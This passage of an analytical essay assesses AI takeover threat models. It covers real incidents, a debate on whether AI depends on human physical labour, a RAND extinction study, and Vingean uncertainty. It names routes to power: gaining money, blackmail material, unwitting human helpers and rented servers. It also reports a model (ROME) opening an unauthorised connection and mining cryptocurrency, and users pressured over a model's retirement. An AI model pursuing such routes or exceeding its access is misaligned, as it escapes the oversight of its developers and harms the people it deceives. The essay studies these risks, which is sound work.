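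Nobody had set this as a goal. OpenAI had trained a model that people liked, and its users organised themselves. They gained about six more months of access, on OpenAI's terms. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could pass an emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would finally retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and gave as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The second campaign failed. OpenAI had used the first round of complaints to make its newer models warmer, and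 most customers had moved on.

The remaining users could not run GPT-4o themselves, because OpenAI never released its weights. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told developers that they could still use the model through the company's paid API. Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the latest version from the API and left an older one from November 2024. If OpenAI had released the weights, a few hundred devoted users could have rented hardware and kept GPT-4o running for as long as they liked.

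*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This has happened. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a smart AI could do far more if it were trying. It probably could, but it would have to do so on OpenAI's servers, where the company can read the conversations and retrain the model, and its followers would need more leverage than cancelling their subscriptions.

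### Money that belonged to somebody else

Truth Terminal, an account on X, is the best-known case of an AI that got rich. Andy Ayrey trained the model behind it partly on transcripts of chatbots talking to each other, and it posted crude jokes, philosophy and requests for money. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency based on one of its running jokes, and the account promoted it. Within weeks the coins were worth a total of more than $1 billion. People had sent some of them to the account's wallet, which was by then worth millions.

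Ayrey designed the character, chose which posts to publish and held the keys to the wallet. Other people created the coin and bid up its price. The AI contributed by attracting attention, which gives such a coin most of its value. The coin has since lost more than 90% of its peak value. Like Nakamoto's fortune, this one was hard to spend or repeat. The money gave Ayrey some power, and Ayrey could take back any that it gave the AI.

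For Project Vend in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later. Anthropic staff talked it into discounts and bought tungsten cubes from it for less than it had paid. At one point it told customers that it would put on a blazer and tie and deliver their orders in person, although it had no body.

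Newer Claude models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. With better tools for tracking costs and an AI "chief executive" to supervise, the business opened in New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. It also offered someone work as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and was ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. At about the same time, Wall Street Journal reporters used forged board documents to persuade a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

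Real customers treat the shop as a game and tell each other what works, which makes it easier to exploit than the simulated vending machines. Models have improved a great deal since then, and I would not expect a 2026 model to fall for tungsten cubes. But the ownership hasn't changed. Anthropic supplied the premises, the starting money and a patient set of customers, and could end the experiment or replace the manager at any time.

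### Inside other people's systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China denied involvement. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

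If that estimate is right, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets as before. However, the attackers got into only a small number of the 30 targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check what it found. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the victims. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its account.

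The campaign stopped because the company running the model on its computers objected. A group using a model with downloadable weights would have no such supplier, but its model would be a few months behind the best in capability.

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, set AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. They reported that the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it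 had followed the standards of security research.

Both companies therefore agree that the agents got in, but disagree about how much it matters. The weights would matter most to an AI that wanted to escape, and Anthropic says they stayed out of reach. But salaries and private messages would be useful to an AI that needs helpers, because they could reveal who is unhappy, in trouble or hiding something. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers had to put that kind of secret into the model's inbox. Cathedral's agents apparently got far enough to look for such secrets themselves, but had no use for them because their owners had asked only for a demonstration.

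### Getting people to turn up

If Anyone Builds It mentions two early cases of AI bringing groups of people together in person. One came from AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. In the first half of 2025, it had several AI agents write a story and try to celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents had computers and email but no budget for a venue. They wasted a lot of time, partly on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. In June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for an interactive reading. A human volunteer ran the event on site because the agents couldn't attend.

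Sage set the goal, and the event ended when the story did. The evening was pleasant and a fair test of organising, but the guests knew that AIs had invited them. For many, that novelty was surely the attraction, and it would fade as such invitations became common.

On 31 October 2024 hundreds of people, or thousands by some reports, lined O'Connell Street in Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They had seen it on a Halloween events website, or in social media posts that repeated the listing, and they stayed until the police asked them to leave. If Anyone Builds It attributes this to a language model that wasn't even trying. But the website's owner, Nazir Ali, told reporters that his staff had made a mistake about the event and that AI had only helped with the writing.

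On either account, no AI had a goal. The site existed to earn money from advertisements, and Ali got the visitors. The case is weak evidence about persuasion, because Dublin had held Halloween parades before and people were glad to believe in another. It does show how easily a false notice can move a crowd that already wants to go somewhere. But a crowd that has come for a parade won't do much else, and this one went home within about an hour, once people noticed that nothing was happening.

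### Who passed things on

Most of the steps in the written scenarios have now happened at least once. AI systems have attracted money, run a small business, won followers, entered other organisations' computers and brought people to a park. For each case, the table shows the next step the system would have needed to take towards power, and who controlled that step.

| Case | What the AI achieved | What it would have needed next | Who controlled that |
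|---|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman | Possibly some hiring | A budget of its own | Whoever paid for the account |
| GPT-4o | Users who campaigned for it | A computer outside OpenAI | OpenAI, which kept the weights |
| Truth Terminal | Millions on paper | A way to spend them | Ayrey |
| Project Vend | Routine buying and selling | The right to keep the profit | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Espionage campaign | Entry to a few organisations | A use for the stolen data | The human operators |
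| Cathedral's agents | Entry to Anthropic's business systems | A use for the records | Cathedral |
| AI Village | 23 guests | A reason for them to do more | The guests |

In each row, getting from one resource to the next depended on people. That is partly because the systems' owners designed them that way, so it doesn't prove that the systems couldn't have managed the next step. But turning money into computers, or stolen records into an obedient helper, takes a separate skill that none of these cases tested. Zhu and Cai reach a similar view from the technical literature up to August 2026. They find better evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that they can reliably pursue a goal on their own, with results that an outsider could verify.

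The nearest thing to an exception happened during training. At the end of 2025, researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* that a model called ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and the company's security alarms detected the activity. This is more worrying than anything in the table, because the model used access and computing power to seek money without a person choosing that aim. The researchers treated it as a side effect of the training. They described no plan for the coins, and the model doesn't seem to have hired anyone, copied itself or tried to hide for long. It joined two links briefly, on hardware that its developers controlled.

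No public case goes further than that. This is reassuring only to the extent that more serious cases would have come to light. A company published or confirmed most of these incidents, so an AI that had combined several links unnoticed would not be on the list. A large fortune or a large group of helpers would be hard to overlook for long. An agent that did a little freelance work and rented one server with the proceeds could easily escape notice, but it would have very little power.

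## What a digital-only AI would still need from people

A digital-only AI that rented its own server would still need people to keep it running by repairing power lines, delivering fuel, replacing broken parts and making new chips. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this dependence is a strong reason to doubt that software could take over the world. He argued in 2023 that hardly any robots were agile enough to repair overhead lines, drive trucks or swap out failing servers. In his view, controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and an AI would start with none of them.

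The argument is strong because it barely depends on how clever the AI is. A brilliant engineer locked in a room could work out which cable had failed, but someone else would have to repair it.

### What has to keep working

Some of the work that keeps computers running is mental, and an AI could take it over. In February 2021 a winter storm shut down so many Texan power stations that the state's grid came within five minutes of complete collapse. Operators saved it by cutting off power to millions of customers, and a program could have given the same orders. But other work is physical. O*NET's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, a page in a US database of occupations, lists splicing cables with hand tools, pulling cable off reels on trucks, and trimming trees near the lines. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failures spread until about 50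 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

No one has tested how long a modern economy would run without people, so the times in the table are rough estimates based on how operators normally run these systems.

| What the AI needs | How long it would last without human work | What people do with their hands |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Until a pump or chiller fails, and then minutes | Replace pumps and fix leaks |
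| Grid electricity | Probably days in most places, longer near a large dam | Move coal, repair lines, cut back trees |
| Backup generators | One to three days | Deliver diesel |
| Transport | Mostly stops at once | Drive, load and unload |
| Chips already installed | Years, if they have power | Swap failed parts |
| New chips | Production stops within hours or days | Service the machines, mine and refine the materials |

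Electricity is the most urgent problem. Gas plants generate about 40% of American electricity and keep almost no fuel on site, so they need working pipelines. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months without refuelling, but it shuts down automatically when it loses its connection to the grid.

Chips would last much longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, about 60% would still work after five years. Cotra points out that a population of AIs could at first grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. The computing needed for a given level of performance has been falling much faster than 9% a year, so the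 number of copies could keep rising for years even as chips failed, as long as somebody kept the power on.

Replacing the chips would be far harder. The Texas storm also shut down Samsung's chip factory in Austin, which needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal production, even with all its staff available. In his Asterisk debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

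Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because they badly need more chips, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The first reply is quite convincing for chip factories, where there is a lot of money to be made, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them. Learning by trial and error would also require people or machines to carry out the trials.

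### How many robots?

Robots are the obvious substitute for people, and Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how soon they will be good enough. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20. One of his reasons is the slow spread of Starship's small delivery robots, which he saw on a university campus six years before the debate. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't, even though the company has grown a great deal.

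Cotra says manufacturers are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects these are of little use because of bad brains rather than bad bodies. If she is right, a more capable AI could make existing robots much more useful by controlling them. RAND similarly warns that a single software update could turn millions of robots hostile. Lee suspects the problem is the bodies, especially the hands, which struggle to pick things up without crushing them and have far fewer touch sensors than human hands, a shortage that software updates can't fix.

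The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. That November, the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That is a respectable pace of about 72 parts an hour, but the robots were doing one task in a building designed around it. Factories also had about 4.7 million ordinary industrial robots in 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor that can't walk over to a broken machine and repair it.

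Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Starting from 13,000 robots in 2025, annual doubling would bring production to a million a month in about 2035. In *AI 2027*, production reaches that rate at the end of 2028. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories, perhaps with unskilled workers following an AI's instructions at first. He compared this to wartime industry, but the wartime buildup was slower. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Better management would have helped, but Ford also had to wait for machine tools and train thousands of workers.

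Lee's reply to Cotra was that production is only half the problem, because a robot that breaks down every week is of little use. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

robots at work ≈ robots made per year × working life in years

If factories made ten million robots a year, 50 million would be at work if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Lee guesses that an AI civilisation would still need tens of millions of human bodies, because machines would leave a small part of many jobs undone, and those jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra thinks that millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Neither has a detailed count, but Lee's point about geography makes thousands look too low.

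Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could do without robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts this would be quick, but he accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find some substitute for robots eventually. A slightly superhuman AI couldn't rely on finding one.

### Thought and experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected more broadly in The Technium's *Thinkism* in 2008, mocking the idea that an AI could solve the world's problems just by thinking about them. His example was an early version of the story about proteins ordered by post. He wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and an AI can't speed up a cell's metabolism.

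*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways around this: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. A thousand month-long experiments run one after another would take 83 years. Running a hundred at once would reduce that to ten months, the same time an AI that needed only ten experiments would take to run them in sequence. Each experiment would still take a month, though, and running them side by side wouldn't help if each depended on the result of the one before.

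*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when governments spent heavily on research and, by its account, radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons all arrived within six years. The example is weaker than it looks, because the war mostly sped up the engineering. Britain had working radar before the war, and a German jet flew a few days before it began.

Protein folding is a better test because Kelly's imagined AI was supposed to solve it within hours. AlphaFold eventually predicted the shapes of proteins without running new experiments, so Kelly underestimated what could be done with existing data. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. An AI can therefore move much faster where people have already done the experiments.

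Lee had a similar argument with readers of Understanding AI. He wrote that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that engineers don't build skyscrapers by watching prototypes fall down. Both are right about their own example, because engineers understand steel frames well enough to trust their calculations, while new rockets still blow up fairly often.

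Kelly's "thinkism" objection applies to inventing things. The North Korean remote workers earned hundreds of millions of dollars without any new science, and an AI doing the same work would not need any either. The objection is a serious problem for the protein story, but it hardly affects Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs only do what skilled people can already do.

### Why killing everyone would have to come late

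An AI that killed everyone before it had robots would lose its electricity within days and stop running. To survive causing human extinction, it would first need robots or something equivalent. This gives people some protection, because a robot economy large enough to replace them would be hard to hide and, while it was still small, easy to bomb.

One reply is that an AI with a few robots might scavenge parts from an empty world and build more, since solar panels last 25 to 30 years. But home-made robots would probably be worse than the originals, and repairs would wear out the tools. A more plausible reply is that the AI wouldn't need to hide. Companies would buy robots openly if robots made them richer, and would help to build whatever the robots couldn't. People would then have created the infrastructure before anyone had a reason to bomb it. An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't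 face this limit, but it would have to be willing to give up everything it might have done afterwards.

RAND examined extinction in more detail in a 2025 study. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the study's lead author, Vermeer, says the team tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI "conclusively an extinction threat". They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, and didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. They looked at three threats.

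Nuclear war would not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive because the population is so large and spread out. A pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but this would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to spare less than one person in 1.6 million, counting those who isolated themselves when they heard about it. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

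Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. He thinks all four could come together, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the more reassuring conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to cause extinction alone. Both summaries are fair, but the second is easier to misread as reassurance about takeover. In RAND's scenarios, an AI might cause extinction using power it already has. For example, an AI able to make hundreds of megatons of industrial gas while evading international monitors would already be enormously powerful.

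Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people have permanently lost control, the AI could take as long as it needed to find the survivors. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, but it doesn't explain how people would lose control in the first place.

The most recent sceptic, the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026), complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science behind a superintelligence with the wrong goals, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He says their writers treat the world like a chessboard, where the smarter player always wins, and forget how long it takes to haul material across the globe. His main target is *AI 2027*, in which the AI kills everyone in 2030. The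 complaint about haulage seems right to me, given how far robot production is from the story's figures. But in that story people have lost control by about December 2027, before robot production reaches a million a month. If Kaveh is right about the robots, the deaths come later or not at all, but people could still lose control on schedule.

### Permits, rivals and slow institutions

Karnofsky's AIs need a headquarters and eventually an army, and Lee doubts they could get either unnoticed. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The staff would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A deserted Pacific island would need ports and an airport first, and the deliveries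 would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

This argument is convincing for an army but less so for a headquarters. Officials don't always find out who they are dealing with. In 2018 the town of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre whose developer, a company called Sharka, turned out to be Google. A server farm also looks the same from outside no matter who controls its programs. In *AI 2027*, the army doesn't have to be secret either, because the government wants one.

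Defenders will also have AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions considered attackers' use of AI incremental so far, because phishing, stolen passwords and known security flaws still work well. They expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws, but also to worsen impersonation and other attacks on human trust. If they are right, a digital-only AI would have less success breaking into computers and more success deceiving people, whose help it would need anyway.

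Lee thinks an AI would be bad at this too, because people trust friends and face-to-face meetings more than text from a stranger. The persuasion experiments only partly contradict him, because the expert humans the AI easily beat were also strangers who could only type. Lee also expects a company to become suspicious if an outsider starts asking its employees strangely specific questions. That suspicion would make it hard for an AI to collect unwritten knowledge, though less so if the company had already hired it.

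In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to know which trials could safely be faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

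Slow adoption would leave an AI seeking power with fewer connected factories, fewer robots and fewer officials who do whatever the software recommends. But a takeover doesn't need every hospital and ministry to adopt AI, and the companies that matter most to it are among the quickest to do so. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. For example, there are legal obstacles to cutting a data centre's power because nobody has yet updated the law. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

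### Ruling people who could stop work

Human rulers depend on other people's labour too, and Lee accepts that an AI might rule in the same way. He thinks it could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, possibly a decade or more before robots can replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this.

Workers sometimes refuse to keep a ruler in power. In the autumn of 2000, miners at Kolubara, whose coal produced about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike to make President Slobodan Milošević accept that he had lost an election. Police failed to break the strike, huge crowds filled Belgrade, and Milošević resigned about a week after the strike began. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 succeeded. Depending on workers is therefore a real weakness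 for a ruler, but many rulers survive even when workers organise against them.

An AI's workers would face a harder decision than the miners. Power lines that serve a data centre also serve homes and hospitals, so refusing to repair them would hurt the strikers' own families first. Many people might not know they were working for an AI. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff already follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack, and would have no way of knowing if somebody else had taken control of it. Lee replied that he couldn't see how that would lead to taking over the world. I can't either, but unwitting workers would be enough to keep an AI supplied. Others would help willingly, for wages or because they liked what the AI gave them.

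Physical dependence therefore matters much more for some outcomes than for others. It doesn't limit an AI's influence, because an AI can persuade, advise or earn money using the same electricity as everyone else. It also doesn't make an AI much easier to remove, because a copy on a rented server shares its power and cooling with other customers, and nobody will shut down a region's grid to get rid of one program.

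A digital-only AI cannot yet sustain itself without people, and it cannot yet wipe out humanity and expect to survive. Both would require robots that can do most of the economy's manual work, cheaply and for years at a time. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such robots will exist, and the 2025 figures are closer to what Lee would expect.

An AI that depends on people for physical work could still take over, but it would take longer. It would have to win over, pay, deceive or frighten enough people to keep the power on, and stop the rest from acting together. That takes time and gives people chances to notice. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AIs and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard the remaining people would be to replace. Workers could then threaten to strike without knowing whether a strike would still have any effect.

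## Why a smarter agent's strategy cannot be predicted

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge sold "Bookworm, Run!", a story in which a link to a computer makes a chimpanzee highly intelligent. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get such a link, and Vinge once tried writing something similar. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

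Campbell presumably meant that writers can't give a character better ideas than they can think of themselves. A novelist can make a character seem smarter by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second, or by having a detective solve a crime that the novelist invented, but neither trick produces a plan that is beyond the writer. People who write takeover scenarios have the same problem. Sable's plans can't be better than the best that Yudkowsky and Soares could come up with, so they are a poor guide to what a better planner would do.

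According to Vinge's principle, we can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than us will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they had to build a machine whose moves they couldn't predict.

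They still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think that it would often succeed. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent gets smarter, we become less sure which moves it will make and more sure that they will serve its goal.

### Two players, one forecast

Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue is about to make the first move of a game. It has 20 legal moves, and we have no idea which it will choose, so we give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue moves at random, using the probabilities we assigned to Deep Blue's moves, so our forecasts for the two players are identical in every position. Yet we expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, since even a beginner can usually beat someone who moves at random.

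For example, imagine two candidates taking an exam in a language we can't read, with 100 multiple-choice questions and four options for each. One candidate is an expert and the other chooses answers by rolling a four-sided die. For any single question, we would give each option a 25% chance of being either candidate's answer. But we would expect the expert to score close to 100 and the other candidate about 25, because the expert will probably choose the right answer to each question, even though we don't know which it is.

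Deep Blue's moves are also connected to which moves are good, something we can't see. Forecasting one move at a time leaves out that connection. If five of the 20 moves in each position were good enough to hold the game, RandomBlue would play 40 good moves in a row about once in 10²⁴ games, while Deep Blue would do it routinely. Someone with unlimited time to calculate could work out which moves were good and predict both the moves and the result. We can't do that calculation, so we can predict only the result.

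A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it has seen something we missed, so we should expect to do worse than before, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), which gave an earlier version of this example with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, noticed that surprises make us more confident that Kasparov will win and that the random player will lose. A baffling move is therefore evidence of genius only if we already have some reason to think that the player is good.

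Another reader asked what would happen if a stronger player made the forecasts. A player that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities Kasparov assigned to his own moves, would be very strong. If his forecasts were perfect, it would play as Kasparov does. The better we can predict a player's moves, the stronger the player we could build from our predictions, and Vinge's principle describes the case where the predictions are perfect.

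### What a confident forecast needs

People often predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that he is in a city he doesn't know and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

Yudkowsky calls this a remarkable situation, but one reader replied that every control system is like this. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. I think the reader is right, and the comparison shows that to predict the outcome, we have to know the system's goal and have some reason to think it can get there from where it is, since a thermostat can't keep a house at 20°C if the boiler is too small.

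We know that Deep Blue is trying to win and that the starting position gives both sides a reasonable chance. We know much less about an AI trying to gain power over the world from a rented server. *The Futility of Intelligence* illustrates the problem by taking sentences, such as one about a superhuman intelligence using the internet to acquire physical manipulators, and replacing "intelligence" with "magic". The new sentences seem to explain just as much as the old ones.

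This is a fair objection to anyone who argues only that the AI would succeed because it is very clever. Cleverness doesn't guarantee a win from every position, and real games between unequal players can show how large a handicap skill can overcome. The North Korean remote workers and the self-copying experiments are valuable as evidence about the AI's position, which we would have no reason to examine if we explained its success as "magic". They show that someone who can only send data can, at least under some conditions, earn money, hire helpers and run copies elsewhere.

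### Plans we couldn't hold in mind

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes how Vingean uncertainty affects our picture of an agent's options. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might try, but the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

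An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us, by searching among possibilities that people find hard to think about. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program modelled on natural selection had to find a circuit that produced a regular signal. One of the winning circuits generated no signal of its own, but had become a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. The program understood nothing about radio, so an unexpected strategy is weak evidence of a superior mind.

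Noughts and crosses is the exception, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Yudkowsky warns that this holds only while the opponent can do nothing except play. If it could turn its own circuits into a radio and get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch us. Two companion entries generalise the warning. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich when it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search and its known rules don't let us set firm limits on what can happen. It lists examples roughly from narrow to rich, and puts real-world noughts and crosses after the abstract game of Go. *Real is rich* lists ways to win a real chess game without playing better chess, such as bribing the referees or moving a piece while the opponent isn't looking.

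All of those tricks are easy to understand once someone mentions them, and so was a famous trick in cryptography. Mathematicians had spent years studying whether anyone could break certain ciphers mathematically. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out the secret key by timing how long a computer took to use it, without solving the mathematical problem that was supposed to protect it. Other cryptographers could see that the attack would work as soon as they read about it.

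Strong cognitive uncontainability is worse. *Strong uncontainability* defines it as the case where, even if somebody told us the precise strategy, we wouldn't expect it to work until we had also learned further background facts. The eleventh-century person looking at a design for an air conditioner is in this position. In that paper's version of the example, the missing facts include how a gas's pressure relates to its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Yudkowsky adds that people at the time could have understood a simpler solution, such as running cold river water over surfaces in the house.

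Vinge liked to make a similar point about explaining things afterwards. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says that Mark Twain could get used to our century in a day or two if someone brought him here and explained it, but no one could explain it to a goldfish.

| Who sees the plan | What they see | Would they have thought of it? | Would they recognise that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
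| Cryptographers in 1996 | Kocher's timing attack | Most hadn't | Yes, from the description |
| Someone in the eleventh century | A sketch of an air conditioner | No | Only after learning the physics |
| A goldfish | Anything we do | No | Never |

A slightly superhuman AI is in the first row, because people could check its plans once they were written down. The other two rows describe a far superhuman AI, and *Strong uncontainability* leaves open which of them would apply. The difference matters if the AI is helping us and wants to explain itself, but it matters much less if we are trying to list an enemy's options, because an enemy won't teach us the physics behind them.

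Vinge (1993) had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, between "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity", something more than that. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. That still seems true of Karnofsky's scenario, which assumes large numbers of roughly human minds. All the evidence from precedents, scenarios and experiments comes from the first row of the table, because people had to recognise a route as workable before they could write it down.

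### Would an AI really know things we don't?

*Strong uncontainability* gives two main reasons to expect plans from the lower rows. First, people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen twentieth-century technology, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation with no important facts left to discover. Second, some domains are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the main example, since people keep finding surprising ways to influence each other.

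History gives strong evidence that such facts exist, but weaker evidence that an AI could find them quickly. People needed centuries of experiments to get from the river water to the air conditioner. Kelly's criticism of "thinkism", the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, applies here. A digital-only AI that needed new physics would have to get people to run the equipment, and those people could see the results too.

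Psychology is more worrying because an AI can experiment on people just by talking to them. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could try more approaches in a day than psychologists have tried in a century. Experiments so far haven't found a mysterious way of persuading people. The AI that beat the debaters did use persuasion, but its advantage came mostly from speed. But people can more or less understand the AI systems tested so far, and we have no reason to think the results set a limit for much better ones.

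### Finding a route and excluding one

A list of routes by which an AI might gain power can prove that power is attainable, since only one of them has to work. But even if every route on the list fails, or people manage to block them all, the AI may still have a working route that nobody listed.

Case studies of a slightly superhuman AI can show the minimum that a far superhuman AI could do, but not the maximum. Any route that works for the slightly superhuman AI should also work for a more capable one with the same access. The more capable AI may also succeed on routes where the other failed for lack of skill, and it will have other routes as well.

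A search that finds nothing can still be evidence, even though it isn't proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a working route if there was one. If *p* is our initial estimate that a working route exists, and *f* is the chance that the search would find it, then after an unsuccessful search the estimate should be

*p*(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *pf*)

Suppose we start with a 50% estimate, chosen only for illustration, that a working route exists, and then a search finds none. If the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing route (*f* = 0.9), the estimate falls to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to 47%. If we wouldn't have recognised the route even while looking straight at it, *f* is zero and the estimate stays at 50%. This is why strong uncontainability matters so much. When a long and imaginative search by many people finds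 nothing, that could be quite reassuring about a slightly superhuman AI, but it is very weak evidence against the routes that should worry us most with a far superhuman one.

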